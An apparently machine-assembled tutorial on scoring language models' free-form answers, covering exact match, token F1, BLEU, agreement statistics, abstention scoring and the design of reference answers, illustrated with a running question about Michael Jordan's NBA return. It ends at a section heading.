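# Scoring Free-Form Answers from Language Models: Exact Match, N-gram Overlap, Learned Metrics and Model Judges

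## What it means to score a free-form answer

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to a question by writing text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare such models, usually with one or more correct answers stored beside each question. Something has to turn each of a model's answers into a number before a percentage can appear on a leaderboard, and readers rarely see this step.

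A *response* is the text that a model produces. A *reference answer* is an answer stored with the question as correct. A *scorer* is any procedure that turns a response into a score, such as a rule for comparing strings, a formula that counts shared words, a neural network trained on human ratings or a second language model with written instructions. People can score responses too, and their judgement is the standard for testing the other methods. But human evaluation is slow and expensive, as *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) notes. A benchmark may need tens of thousands of verdicts for every new model.

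### A set too large to list

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats scoring as a question of set membership. A model receives a question $Q$ and produces a response $R$. The strings that correctly answer $Q$ form a set $A_Q$, and scoring the response means deciding whether $R \in A_Q$.

A benchmark doesn't list all of $A_Q$. It stores a few members, often just one. If the set has only one member, comparing two strings is enough to score an answer. But most questions have many correct answers, because the same fact can be phrased in many ways and each phrasing can appear inside a longer sentence. A scorer is therefore a rule for extrapolating from the stored answers to the unlisted ones. A strict rule rejects correct answers that differ too much from the stored ones, while a looser rule accepts more of them but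 also accepts some wrong answers.

In some domains, it is easy to extrapolate from a reference answer to other correct answers. A mathematical result may be written in infinitely many equivalent ways, but software can often use fixed rules to show that two of them are equal. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by showing the model the options, which changes the task from producing an answer to picking one.

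Treating scoring as set membership assumes that $A_Q$ is well defined and that the stored references belong to it. Real benchmarks break both assumptions. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, cite the question "when does the next episode of iZombie air?", whose answer depends on the day of asking, and a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico whose stored answer is wrong. In their data, ambiguous questions and wrong references accounted for 14% of the correct answers that string comparison rejected. The more sophisticated scorers they tried did hardly better on these cases, as one would expect, because the faults are in the questions and references given to the scorer.

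### From copied spans to written sentences

String comparison became the standard because it suited an earlier task, extractive reading comprehension. In this task, a system gets a passage and a question and must return a span, a stretch of words copied from the passage. The best-known dataset for this task is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions and highlighted the smallest segment of the paragraph that answered each one.

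This design greatly reduces the number of possible responses. A 100-word paragraph contains 5,050 spans, and only a few of them overlap the right place. Most of the remaining variation is in where the answer begins and ends, so Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two additional answers from other workers for each development and test question. They listed easier evaluation among the benefits of the span format. Even so, people did not always choose the same span, and human performance was 86.8% on F1, a measure of word overlap.

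Question-answering systems later began to generate answers as well as extract them. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of datasets and metrics, distinguishes extractive readers, which locate the start and end of an answer in a text, from generative readers, which compose the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A large language model can also answer without a passage, from what it absorbed in training, so nothing ties its wording to that of the reference answer.

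Kamalloo and colleagues ran 12 systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google queries with short answers, and had people judge every distinct answer. They also scored the answers by exact match, which counts a response as correct only if it equals a reference answer after light clean-up. Given only the question, InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. When the prompt included 64 sample questions with their short answers, its exact-match score rose by 21 points, to 33.9%, while its human-judged score rose by about four, to 75.8%. Most of the exact-match gain therefore came from a change in the format of the answers.

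The effect persists in models much newer than InstructGPT. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about images and requested a single word or phrase in reply. On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, between 28% and 48% of the responses that the official scorer had marked wrong were acceptable, depending on the model. For example, one model read the livery of a jet as "Air France", but the stored answer was "Airfrance". On a set of machine-written questions about charts, most of which had numbers or similarly closed answers, the share was between 0% and 4%. This fits the set-membership picture well, because a number can be written correctly in far fewer ways than the text of a sign.

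Ye and colleagues describe the official score as a mixture of whether an answer's content is right and whether it is in the form the scorer requires. Researchers increasingly use a language model to separate the two. In a typical case, *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a decision-making model, uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader because word comparison also measures an answer's form.

### Correctness and quality

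All of these examples concern *correctness*, since a response either gives the required fact or does not. Translations, summaries and advice have to be judged on *quality*. A sentence has many acceptable translations, some better than others, and one may be more fluent while another is more faithful. For such tasks the set $A_Q$ has no sharp boundary, and a reference is one of many good answers. Chandak and colleagues therefore exclude translation and summarisation from the tasks that comparison with a reference answer can settle.

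Scorers developed for one kind of task are nonetheless used for the other. BLEU, a formula for judging machine translation, and ROUGE, which judges summaries, both count word sequences that the response shares with a reference. Srivastava and Memon list them as the official measures for MS MARCO, a set of more than a million questions from a search engine's logs. They also report the objection that when the answer is yes or no, or a name, changing one word can make a correct answer wrong while most of the overlap remains. The same change may be only a minor error in a long translation.

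A preference for an answer can be mistaken for evidence that the answer is correct. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors see two anonymous responses and vote for one. Two inexpensive judges agreed with the voters more often than two larger ones did. Han and Kim warn that this shows the cheaper judges' preferences are closer to the voters', not that their verdicts are more correct.

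### One question, four responses

A single question can carry most of these difficulties, and it will serve as the test case for each scorer:

*When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?*

The benchmark might store a short reference, "1995", or a sentence, "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." Kamalloo and colleagues use this pair as an example of exact match rejecting a correct answer because it is a full sentence. Suppose four models respond as follows.

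- **A:** "1995"
- **B:** "He came back in March 1995."
- **C:** "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1994."
- **D:** "2001"

Response A is correct and as brief as possible. B is also correct, and it is more precise than either reference because Jordan, who had retired in October 1993, announced his comeback on March 18, 1995. C is wrong, but it shares seven of its eight words with the sentence reference, while B shares only two of its six. A scorer that rewards shared words may therefore score C above B.

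D is harder to judge because Jordan retired again in 1999 and came back a second time in 2001, to play for the Washington Wizards, and the question does not specify which return it means. D is wrong if the question means the first return, but if either return is acceptable, D belongs to $A_Q$ and the benchmark's author left it out of the references. A scorer that relies on the references alone cannot distinguish these cases.

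### The two errors

A *false rejection* is a correct response scored as wrong. Exact match falsely rejects B when "1995" is the only reference. A *false acceptance* is a wrong response scored as correct, as when a word-counting scorer accepts C.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), which compares scorers with human verdicts, finds that string comparison often rejects answers that people consider correct but seldom accepts ones they consider wrong. Looser scorers reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. In an experiment by Kamalloo and colleagues, exact match rejected 493 answers that people had accepted. Using InstructGPT as the scorer, with the reference in its prompt, cut that number to 149. But it also accepted 30 fabricated or unsupported answers among the 301 that InstructGPT itself had given without sample questions. As a result, it put that system's accuracy at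 77.1%, almost six points too high.

Rejecting correct answers lowers a score and accepting wrong ones raises it, so the two errors can cancel. Suppose 70 of 100 responses are correct, and a scorer rejects seven of the correct ones and accepts six of the wrong ones. The reported accuracy is 69%, one point below the true figure, even though the scorer misjudged 13 responses. The scorer would look excellent from the total alone, but its verdicts would repeatedly mislead anyone using them to find which questions the model gets wrong.

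### Agreement on single responses

This is why researchers test scorers at two levels. An *item-level* test compares the scorer's verdict with a person's on each response. A *system-level* test checks whether the scorer ranks models in the same order as people do.

The obvious item-level measure is the percentage of responses on which scorer and person agree. It flatters the scorer whenever most responses fall on one side. Suppose a person and a scorer both go through 100 responses, with this result:

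| | Person: correct | Person: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts | 88 | 8 |
| Scorer rejects | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 responses, but the scorer rejected only two of the ten wrong ones. A scorer that accepted every response would also have reached 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

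where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share to expect if the two raters kept their overall rates of "correct" and "wrong" but handed out the verdicts independently. In the table the scorer accepts 96% of responses and the person 90%, so by chance they would both say "correct" on 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864 of them and both say "wrong" on 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004. That gives $p_e$ = 0.868 and

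$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.868}{1 - 0.868} \approx 0.24.$$

If half of the 100 responses had been correct, with five errors of each kind, agreement would still have been 90%, but $p_e$ would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.8. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the coefficient as the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

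Some researchers prefer Scott's pi, which has the same formula but estimates $p_e$ from the two raters' pooled rates. In the case above, Scott's pi is 0.23. Thakur and colleagues switched to it because of theoretical objections to kappa. They had language models score answers to 400 trivia questions and found that a judge could agree with people on more than 90% of responses while its estimate of a model's accuracy was off by more than ten points. For judges with pi above 0.8, the error was at most about five points.

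These coefficients depend heavily on the task. Ye and colleagues compared their model judge with people on 570 responses, asking only whether each answer was acceptable, and obtained a kappa of 0.917. The five judges of Han and Kim, who had to pick the better of two responses, reached a median of 0.22. The judges' failures may not explain the whole difference. Each human judgment in Han and Kim's data is a single visitor's vote, and the sample excluded votes for a tie but let the judges declare one, so every tie they declared counted as a disagreement. Still, a high kappa on matters of fact clearly does not justify trusting the same kind of scorer on matters of taste.

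### Agreement on rankings

Many users of a benchmark care less about a model's exact score than about which model is better. For them the relevant measure is a rank correlation, most often Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if the scorer and the people put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $n$ models,

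$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)},$$

as *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of model-based evaluation, gives it. Identical rankings yield 1 and reversed rankings −1. Han and Kim compared nine systems, which makes 36 pairs. Their best judges reached a tau of 0.89, meaning two pairs in the wrong order. A tau of 0.67 means six, and the 0.17 of their worst judge means 15.

A scorer can rank models well even when it judges individual answers poorly. Thakur and colleagues tried a simple containment rule, which accepts any response that includes a reference string. Its pi was only 0.64, but its ranking of nine models had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. A scorer that is too strict with every model to about the same degree lowers all their scores without changing their order.

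A scorer can rank models wrongly when it is stricter with some than with others. Across the 12 systems that Kamalloo and colleagues evaluated, exact match had a tau of just 0.23 with human judgement. In their published accuracies, exact match puts 24 of the 66 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and 17 of those 24 involve one of the two InstructGPT set-ups. Human judgement raised the accuracy of the ten systems built for short-answer questions by 13 to 22 points each, and that of the InstructGPT set-ups by 42 and 59. Without InstructGPT, tau rises to about 0.64. The models in the trivia experiment, by contrast, all had five sample answers in their prompts, which probably made their responses similar in form. A scorer's record on one group of models is therefore weak evidence of how well it will score a new model that writes differently.

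### What each scorer needs

How well a scorer can judge an answer depends first on the information it receives. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 40,000 human ratings of answers, includes an example based on a story in which a prisoner faces two doors. The question is what feature the doors have, and the reference answer is "soundproofed". One response explains in a full sentence, largely in the story's own words, that the doors are heavily soundproofed so that the accused cannot hear what is behind them. People rated it 5 out of 5. BLEU-1, which uses only the response and the reference, gave it 0.07. LERC, a metric that Chen and colleagues trained on human ratings, also uses the passage and the question, and gave it 4.98 out of 5.

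The main scorers differ in their inputs as follows.

| Scorer | What it does | What it needs besides the response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, containment, token F1 | Compares strings or counts shared words | One or more short references |
| BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR | Count shared words and word sequences | One or more references, usually of sentence length or longer |
| BERTScore and similar metrics | Compare a neural network's numerical representations of the two texts | A reference and a pretrained network |
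| BLEURT, LERC | Predict the rating a person would give | A reference and human ratings for training; for LERC also the question and passage |
| Answer matching | Asks a language model whether the response means the same as the reference | The question and a reference |
| Reference-free judging | Asks a language model to rate a response or choose between two | The question and, for a comparison, a second response |
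| Claim checking (FActScore, SAFE) | Splits a long response into single facts and checks each one | A trusted knowledge source or a search engine |
| Rubric scoring | Checks the response against written criteria | The question and the criteria |

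## Writing questions and reference answers that can be scored

Adding one word, "first" or "second", to the Michael Jordan question would have settled whether response D, "2001", is correct. Before any scoring, the question writer has to decide how many answers the question allows, how exact an answer must be, which other wordings count, and what happens when a model declines to answer.

### Questions with more than one answer

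People often ask ambiguous questions because they don't yet know the answer. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from NQ-Open. More than half of the development and test questions had several plausible answers.

In a sample of 100 items, the most common cause of ambiguity (39%) was an event that could be understood in more than one way, as with Jordan's return. Two characters in *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Other questions could refer to either of two people with the same name, or did not specify whether "who sings" meant the band or its singer. Many of these ambiguities become apparent only when someone looks up the facts. The first Harry Potter film had its premiere in London on November 4, 2001 and reached British cinemas on November 16, so "when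 did it come out?" has two answers. Two workers who searched independently often found different sets of answers, so Min and colleagues had a third person check the development and test questions.

Min and colleagues pair each answer with a minimally edited question. "When did Michael Jordan first return to the NBA?" goes with 1995, and the same question with "second" instead of "first" goes with 2001. A benchmark can ask the edited questions separately, or it can keep the vague one and ask for all the answers. They score a set of answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the given answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the reference answers that the model found). Response D has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If "1995" were the only reference answer, it would score 0. The same calculation also works for questions that ask for a list.

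*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer rather than a set of answers. Question writers had to write "which city" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

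When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, 2.8% still had real problems. One question asked for a distance without specifying driving or flying. Another asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015. This is the same problem as response D's, and it remained even though two people had already agreed on one of the years.

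Other questions are clear but have an unlimited number of good answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) excludes these questions when it scores response quality, because no finite list of references could cover all their good answers. They need a different kind of scorer.

### Answers that go stale

The question about Michael Jordan had one answer in 1996, but his second comeback in 2001 made the same wording ambiguous.

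A reference can also become false over time. *CFMatch* (2024) mentions a dataset from 2016 that lists only "Burj Khalifa" as the world's tallest building. Once a taller building opens, the scorer will reject answers that correctly name it and accept the outdated answer.

Question writers usually guard against answers that change over time by fixing the time in the question. Wei and colleagues required wording such as "Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy in Season 13", although they banned "as of 2023" as contrived. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a set of factuality benchmarks, likewise accepts only questions about facts that don't change or questions that contain a date, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?" The date still has to be chosen with care, because the same question about 1993 has two answers. Bill Clinton replaced George H. W. Bush that January.

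### How specific an answer has to be

The word "when" leaves unclear whether a year is enough. If the benchmark stored "March 18, 1995", a strict scorer would mark response A, "1995", wrong even though it is correct. The exact date would also be ambiguous, because Jordan played his first game the day after he announced his comeback.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, propose storing correct answers at several levels of detail. Their method, GRANOLA, orders the references from the finest level, $G_1$, to the coarsest. A response counts as accurate if it matches any level. It also gets a separate score for informativeness,

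$$e^{-\lambda (i^* - 1)},$$

where $i^*$ is the finest level that it matches and $\lambda$ sets how quickly credit falls. A response that matches nothing gets 0. If the levels for Jordan's return are day, month and year, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, then the full date earns 1, response B ("March 1995") earns 0.61 and response A earns 0.37. Response D still earns nothing, because 2001 is a different answer and not a vaguer version of 1995. Levels of detail therefore don't repair an ambiguous question.

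Yona and colleagues had a language model write coarser answers for 12,452 questions, using short descriptions from the Wikidata database. All 358 answers they checked by hand were factually correct, but some were useless, such as "a music label" for a question asking which music label represents a singer.

Accepting the coarser answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about five points when they answered in the usual way, because they tended to give specific answers even when wrong. The gain was close to 20 points when a model sampled several responses and then stated what they had in common. ChatGPT, for example, gave three different birthdays for a man named Mark Bils, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958. If the only reference is a full date, a model that invents a birthday scores no worse than one that answers "1958".

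But coarse answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues note that a model could give Russia as someone's birthplace just because their name sounds Russian.

Question writers also have to decide how close a numerical answer must be to the reference. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision of SimpleQA, adds an acceptable range to many numerical references. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, with an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365. Counts of up to 50 generally have to match exactly, while medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%. Adding these ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

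A range can also be too wide. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the reference answer allows any figure within about 105,000 of the official one.

### Other names for the same answer

One answer can have many names. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, give the example of a model that named "Tim Cook" as the head of Apple and got no credit because the reference was "Timothy Donald Cook". They looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias they found. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they used the Wikipedia aliases already included in the dataset. They then rescored the same system by exact match.

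| Dataset | References per question, before and after | Exact match, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9% → 36.4% |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9% → 54.7% |
| SQuAD | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9% → 19.6% |

TriviaQA gained the most because 93% of its answers are entities such as people and places, which have aliases. Response B would still fail because no database of names lists "He came back in March 1995".

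Longer lists of accepted answers can only raise a score, and Si and colleagues point out that a list of all possible strings would give every model 100%. They therefore read 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and judged 48, 50 and 47 correct, in the same order as the table.

The mistakes they found elsewhere in their data show why someone should check an alias against the question as well as the name. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, and the reference is "the people's club". The database lists "Everton F. C." as an alias, which names the same club but isn't its nickname. Aliases can't help response D either, since 2001 isn't another name for 1995.

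### When a model declines to answer

If a fifth model replies "I don't know" to the Jordan question, plain accuracy gives it the same zero as a confident wrong answer, so guessing is the best strategy whenever a model is uncertain. SimpleQA separates the two cases with three grades. A response is *correct* if it fully contains the reference and doesn't contradict it, *incorrect* if it contradicts the reference, and *not attempted* if it neither fully contains the reference nor contradicts it.

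Ambiguous questions also make these grades unreliable. In SimpleQA, a response that names the right footballer together with a wrong one is graded incorrect. "He returned in 1995 and again in 2001" could fail for the same reason if the only reference is "1995", even though it is the most complete answer. Asking for clarification doesn't help, because the grading instructions that Haas and colleagues use count a request for more context as not attempted. By contrast, *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) supplies 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a suitable clarifying question as a reference.

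Three grades have to become one number before anyone can rank models by them. Wei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. With $c$ correct answers, $a$ attempts and $n$ questions, this F-score simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{n + a}.$$

One more guess adds 1 to $a$ and, on average, adds $q$ to $c$, where $q$ is the probability that the guess is right. Guessing therefore raises the expected F-score whenever $q$ is greater than $F/2$. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right.

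Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score encourages guessing, and they suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of $k$ points, a guess raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct, $q$, exceeds $k/(1+k)$, which is 90% when $k$ is 9.

This choice can reverse a ranking. In their tests, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly and declined the rest. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4 against 35.0, but if each wrong answer loses one point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher, at −7.2 points per 100 questions against −22.6.

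The prompt also affects scores. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* results page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, began adding an instruction not to abstain and withdrew its earlier scores. The new scores compare what models can recall more fairly, but they show less about whether a model abstains when it should.

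### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas and colleagues also found SimpleQA repetitive. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of its answers were dates. They cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000, mostly by removing questions that shared a source or resembled each other, respecting publishers' restrictions on AI use, and balancing the topics and types of answer. They also removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and another 44 whose sources disagreed about a number by more than 5%.

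These repairs made the benchmark easier, so the researchers favoured difficult questions when choosing which to keep. A question with a wrong reference looks difficult because every well-informed model fails it, so anyone who selects questions by difficulty needs to check the references of those they keep with particular care. Selecting questions that certain models fail can also lower those models' scores. GPT-4o was one of three models whose failures marked a question as difficult, and it scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old.

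Both benchmarks were meant to be hard, but scores have risen quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified in September 2025 with an F-score of 55.6. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On the original SimpleQA, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, which collects published results, lists ERNIE 5.0 at 74.0% in February 2026. Models that could search the web were close to perfect on the verified version in 2025, so it is useful only for testing what a model remembers.

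Faulty references matter more as scores rise. Suppose 3% of references are faulty and a model's answers never match them. In a set of 100 questions, they account for three of the 26 failures of a model that scores 74%, but three of the five failures of a model that scores 95%.

### References for translations and summaries

A sentence usually has too many good translations to list, so the references also favor a particular style. Human translators tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the original, which researchers call translationese. A system that does the same shares more words with the reference than one that writes more naturally.

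Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested how much the wording of references affects BLEU. They took the German references from the 2019 competition of WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, and asked linguists to paraphrase them as much as possible without changing the meaning. Facebook's system, which people had rated best, scored 43.6 BLEU against the original references, only sixth among the seven systems that people rated highest. Against the paraphrases it scored 15.1, the highest of the seven. Across all 22 systems, using the paraphrases raised the correlation between BLEU and human judgement (Kendall's tau) from 0.72 to 0.79.

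The matching phrases explain the improvement. With the original references, the four-token sequence that Facebook's output matched most often was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were content phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". A BLEU score therefore means little without its references, and scores from different reference sets are not comparable.

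The paraphrases gave the best rankings even though people rated them slightly less accurate than the originals. Adding a second ordinary translation didn't help much, presumably because the two shared the same style. BLEU had a tau of 0.76 with the new translation alone and 0.75 with both.

More references can help when responses vary more. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that BLEU scores for chatbot responses to general instructions agreed better with human preferences when there were more model-written references, especially from stronger models. Summaries probably need varied references too, since the writer of each reference chooses which facts to include as well as how to phrase them.

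For its 2026 task on automated evaluation, WMT (2026) replaced freshly written references with corrected machine translations or synthetic references that a program generates and selects. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built synthetic references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference of any kind (*In the Blind*, 2026). Seven models translated 3,277 documents using various prompts, three other models estimated the quality of each translation without a reference, and a program picked one translation per document.

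The first version of this program picked 154 documents that a language detector flagged as in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, but many of the others were in fluent Russian when the task required Kazakh or Armenian. The quality estimates had ranked them above correct translations. Adding a penalty for the wrong language removed them all.

Scoring against the finished synthetic references ranked systems about as well as scoring against human ones. On the segments that had both, chrF, a measure of shared character sequences, had a Kendall's tau with human judgement of 0.83 using the synthetic references and 0.82 using the human ones. But GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the synthetic references, got the highest chrF score and came eighth in the human ratings. One system can therefore have a large advantage even when the overall correlation is good. Kanojia and colleagues recorded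 which model wrote each reference, so others can exclude references written by a system they are scoring.

### Finding missing answers afterwards

Models' responses can reveal gaps in a list of reference answers. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested what models know about the features of Kiswahili and English that matter for early reading lessons. Three language models graded the short answers, with instructions to accept differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing but never synonyms. Under this rule, a valid synonym is marked wrong unless it is on the list. During development, the team noticed that many models were giving the same valid synonym, which wasn't on the list. A native Kiswahili speaker later edited ten questions, mainly to add valid answers.

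Question writers can easily copy this method by grouping the rejected responses to each question by meaning, counting how many models gave each one, and having a person check the largest groups against a source. If 30 of 100 models answered "2001" to the Jordan question while the other rejected answers were scattered over many years, the reference list would be worth rechecking. Models learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Response C's "1994", for example, would be wrong even if many models gave it.

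When no model answers a question correctly, the question may be hard or its reference answer may be wrong. Lelièvre and colleagues kept such questions in the pool and flagged them for an expert, who could tell which was the case.

An audit should sample accepted answers as well as rejected ones, because reviewing only the rejected ones can only raise scores. Haas and colleagues found doubtful acceptances and rejections by having a language model grade each response ten times, with a setting that makes its verdicts vary, and then reading the responses on which the verdicts varied most. After any change to the references, every model needs to be rescored, or the correction will help only the models scored later.

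### A checklist

1. Name the event, person and type of answer that the question means. "In what year did Michael Jordan first return to the NBA?" makes response D plainly wrong.
2. Have a second person answer the question without seeing the reference and search for rival answers.
3. If the answer can change, put a date or another fixed point in the question.
4. State how precise the answer must be, and store any acceptable range or coarser answer.
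5. Add aliases, and check each one against the question.
6. Decide how to score refusals, multiple guesses and requests for clarification, and tell the model whether it may decline.
7. For translations and summaries, record who or what wrote each reference.
8. After the first run, review popular rejected answers, questions that every model failed and a sample of accepted answers. Then rescore every model.

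## Exact match and token F1

The simplest scorer, exact match, compares a response with each reference as a string of characters, and most benchmarks still use it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact match for at least some of their scoring, 40.7% used nothing else, and 17.1% used a language model as a judge. The exact-match figures probably include many multiple-choice tests, where the string is a single letter.

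### The SQuAD procedure

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored SQuAD with two measures, exact match and F1, that ignore punctuation and articles. The details are in Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*. The script cleans the response and every reference in the same four steps:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation marks.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
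4. Reduce every run of spaces to one space.

Write $N(x)$ for the cleaned version of a string $x$, $r$ for the response and $G$ for the set of references. Exact match is then

$$\mathrm{EM}(r, G) = \max_{g \in G} \mathbf{1}[N(r) = N(g)],$$

which is 1 if the response equals any reference after cleaning and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, and a missing response counts as 0.

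Token F1 gives partial credit. The script splits the cleaned strings at the spaces, so a token here is simply a word or a number. Suppose the response has $m$ tokens, the reference has $n$, and they share $s$, counting a repeated word only as often as it occurs in both. Precision is $P = s/m$, recall is $R = s/n$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2s}{m+n}.$$

When a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the highest F1. Word order does not affect F1, so "man bites dog" scores a perfect 1 against "dog bites man".

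F1 suits SQuAD because people who agree on an answer often disagree about where it begins and ends. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was only 77.0%, almost ten points below F1. In one case, one person chose "monsoon trough" and another chose "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives this pair 0, while F1 gives it 2·2/(2+4), or 0.67. When two people's answers come from the same short passage and overlap, they usually meant the same thing.

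The cleaning rules can cause errors on other kinds of answer. Deleting punctuation turns "3.5" into "35" and "-5" into "5", so the script accepts some wrong numbers. It also turns "s-block" into "sblock", which no longer matches "s block". The script deletes the multiple-choice answer "A" because it treats it as an article. If the reference is also "A", the response gets an exact match of 1 but an F1 of 0, because no tokens remain to compare. Running the script on a few answers of each type can reveal such problems before it is reused on a new benchmark.

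### Scoring the four Jordan responses

The table gives the scores of the four responses to "When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?", first with "1995" as the only reference and then with "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." Under containment (third column), a response counts as correct if it includes the reference string.

| Response | Exact match, "1995" | Containment, "1995" | F1, "1995" | Exact match, sentence | F1, sentence |
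|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1995" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B: "He came back in March 1995." | 0 | 1 | 2/7 | 0 | 4/13 |
| C: "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1994." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6/7 |
| D: "2001" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the short reference, the correct answers A and B score at least as high as C and D under all three scorers. Exact match accepts only A. B has six tokens and shares one of them with the reference, so its F1 is 2·1/(6+1) = 2/7. The other five tokens lower its precision, even though "March" makes the answer more informative.

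The sentence reference has seven tokens after "the" is removed. C also has seven and shares six of them, so its F1 is 2·6/(7+7) = 6/7. B shares only "in" and "1995", so it gets 2·2/(6+7) = 4/13, and A gets 2·1/(1+7) = 1/4. C is wrong but scores far above A and B, which are both correct, because F1 gives the year the same weight as every other token, including "to".

Storing both references would give A full marks again, but C would keep its 6/7 because the script takes the best score over all references. Adding a sentence-length reference can make F1 a worse measure overall.

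Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, found the same weakness in reading comprehension. They used ROPES, a dataset about causes and effects whose questions usually offer two possible answers with words in common. Two of the researchers rated 500 model answers from 1 to 5, leaving out answers that matched the reference exactly. F1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with their ratings. In one example, the reference was "tip B" and the model answered "tip A". People gave this answer the lowest rating, but its F1 was 0.66. Article removal reduces "tip A" to "tip", which shares one token with the two in "tip B", so F1 is 2/3. Without this step, F1 would have been 1/2.

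Recent models have not made word overlap more reliable. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru et al., 2026) collected native speakers' ratings of 400 answers that four models gave to questions in Telugu. The Spearman correlation with those ratings was 0.37 for exact match and 0.49 for F1. One question was which regions of India cyclones often hit. The reference answer was "the East coastal regions", and a model that named four states on that coast scored 0 on both measures.

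### Containment and regular expressions

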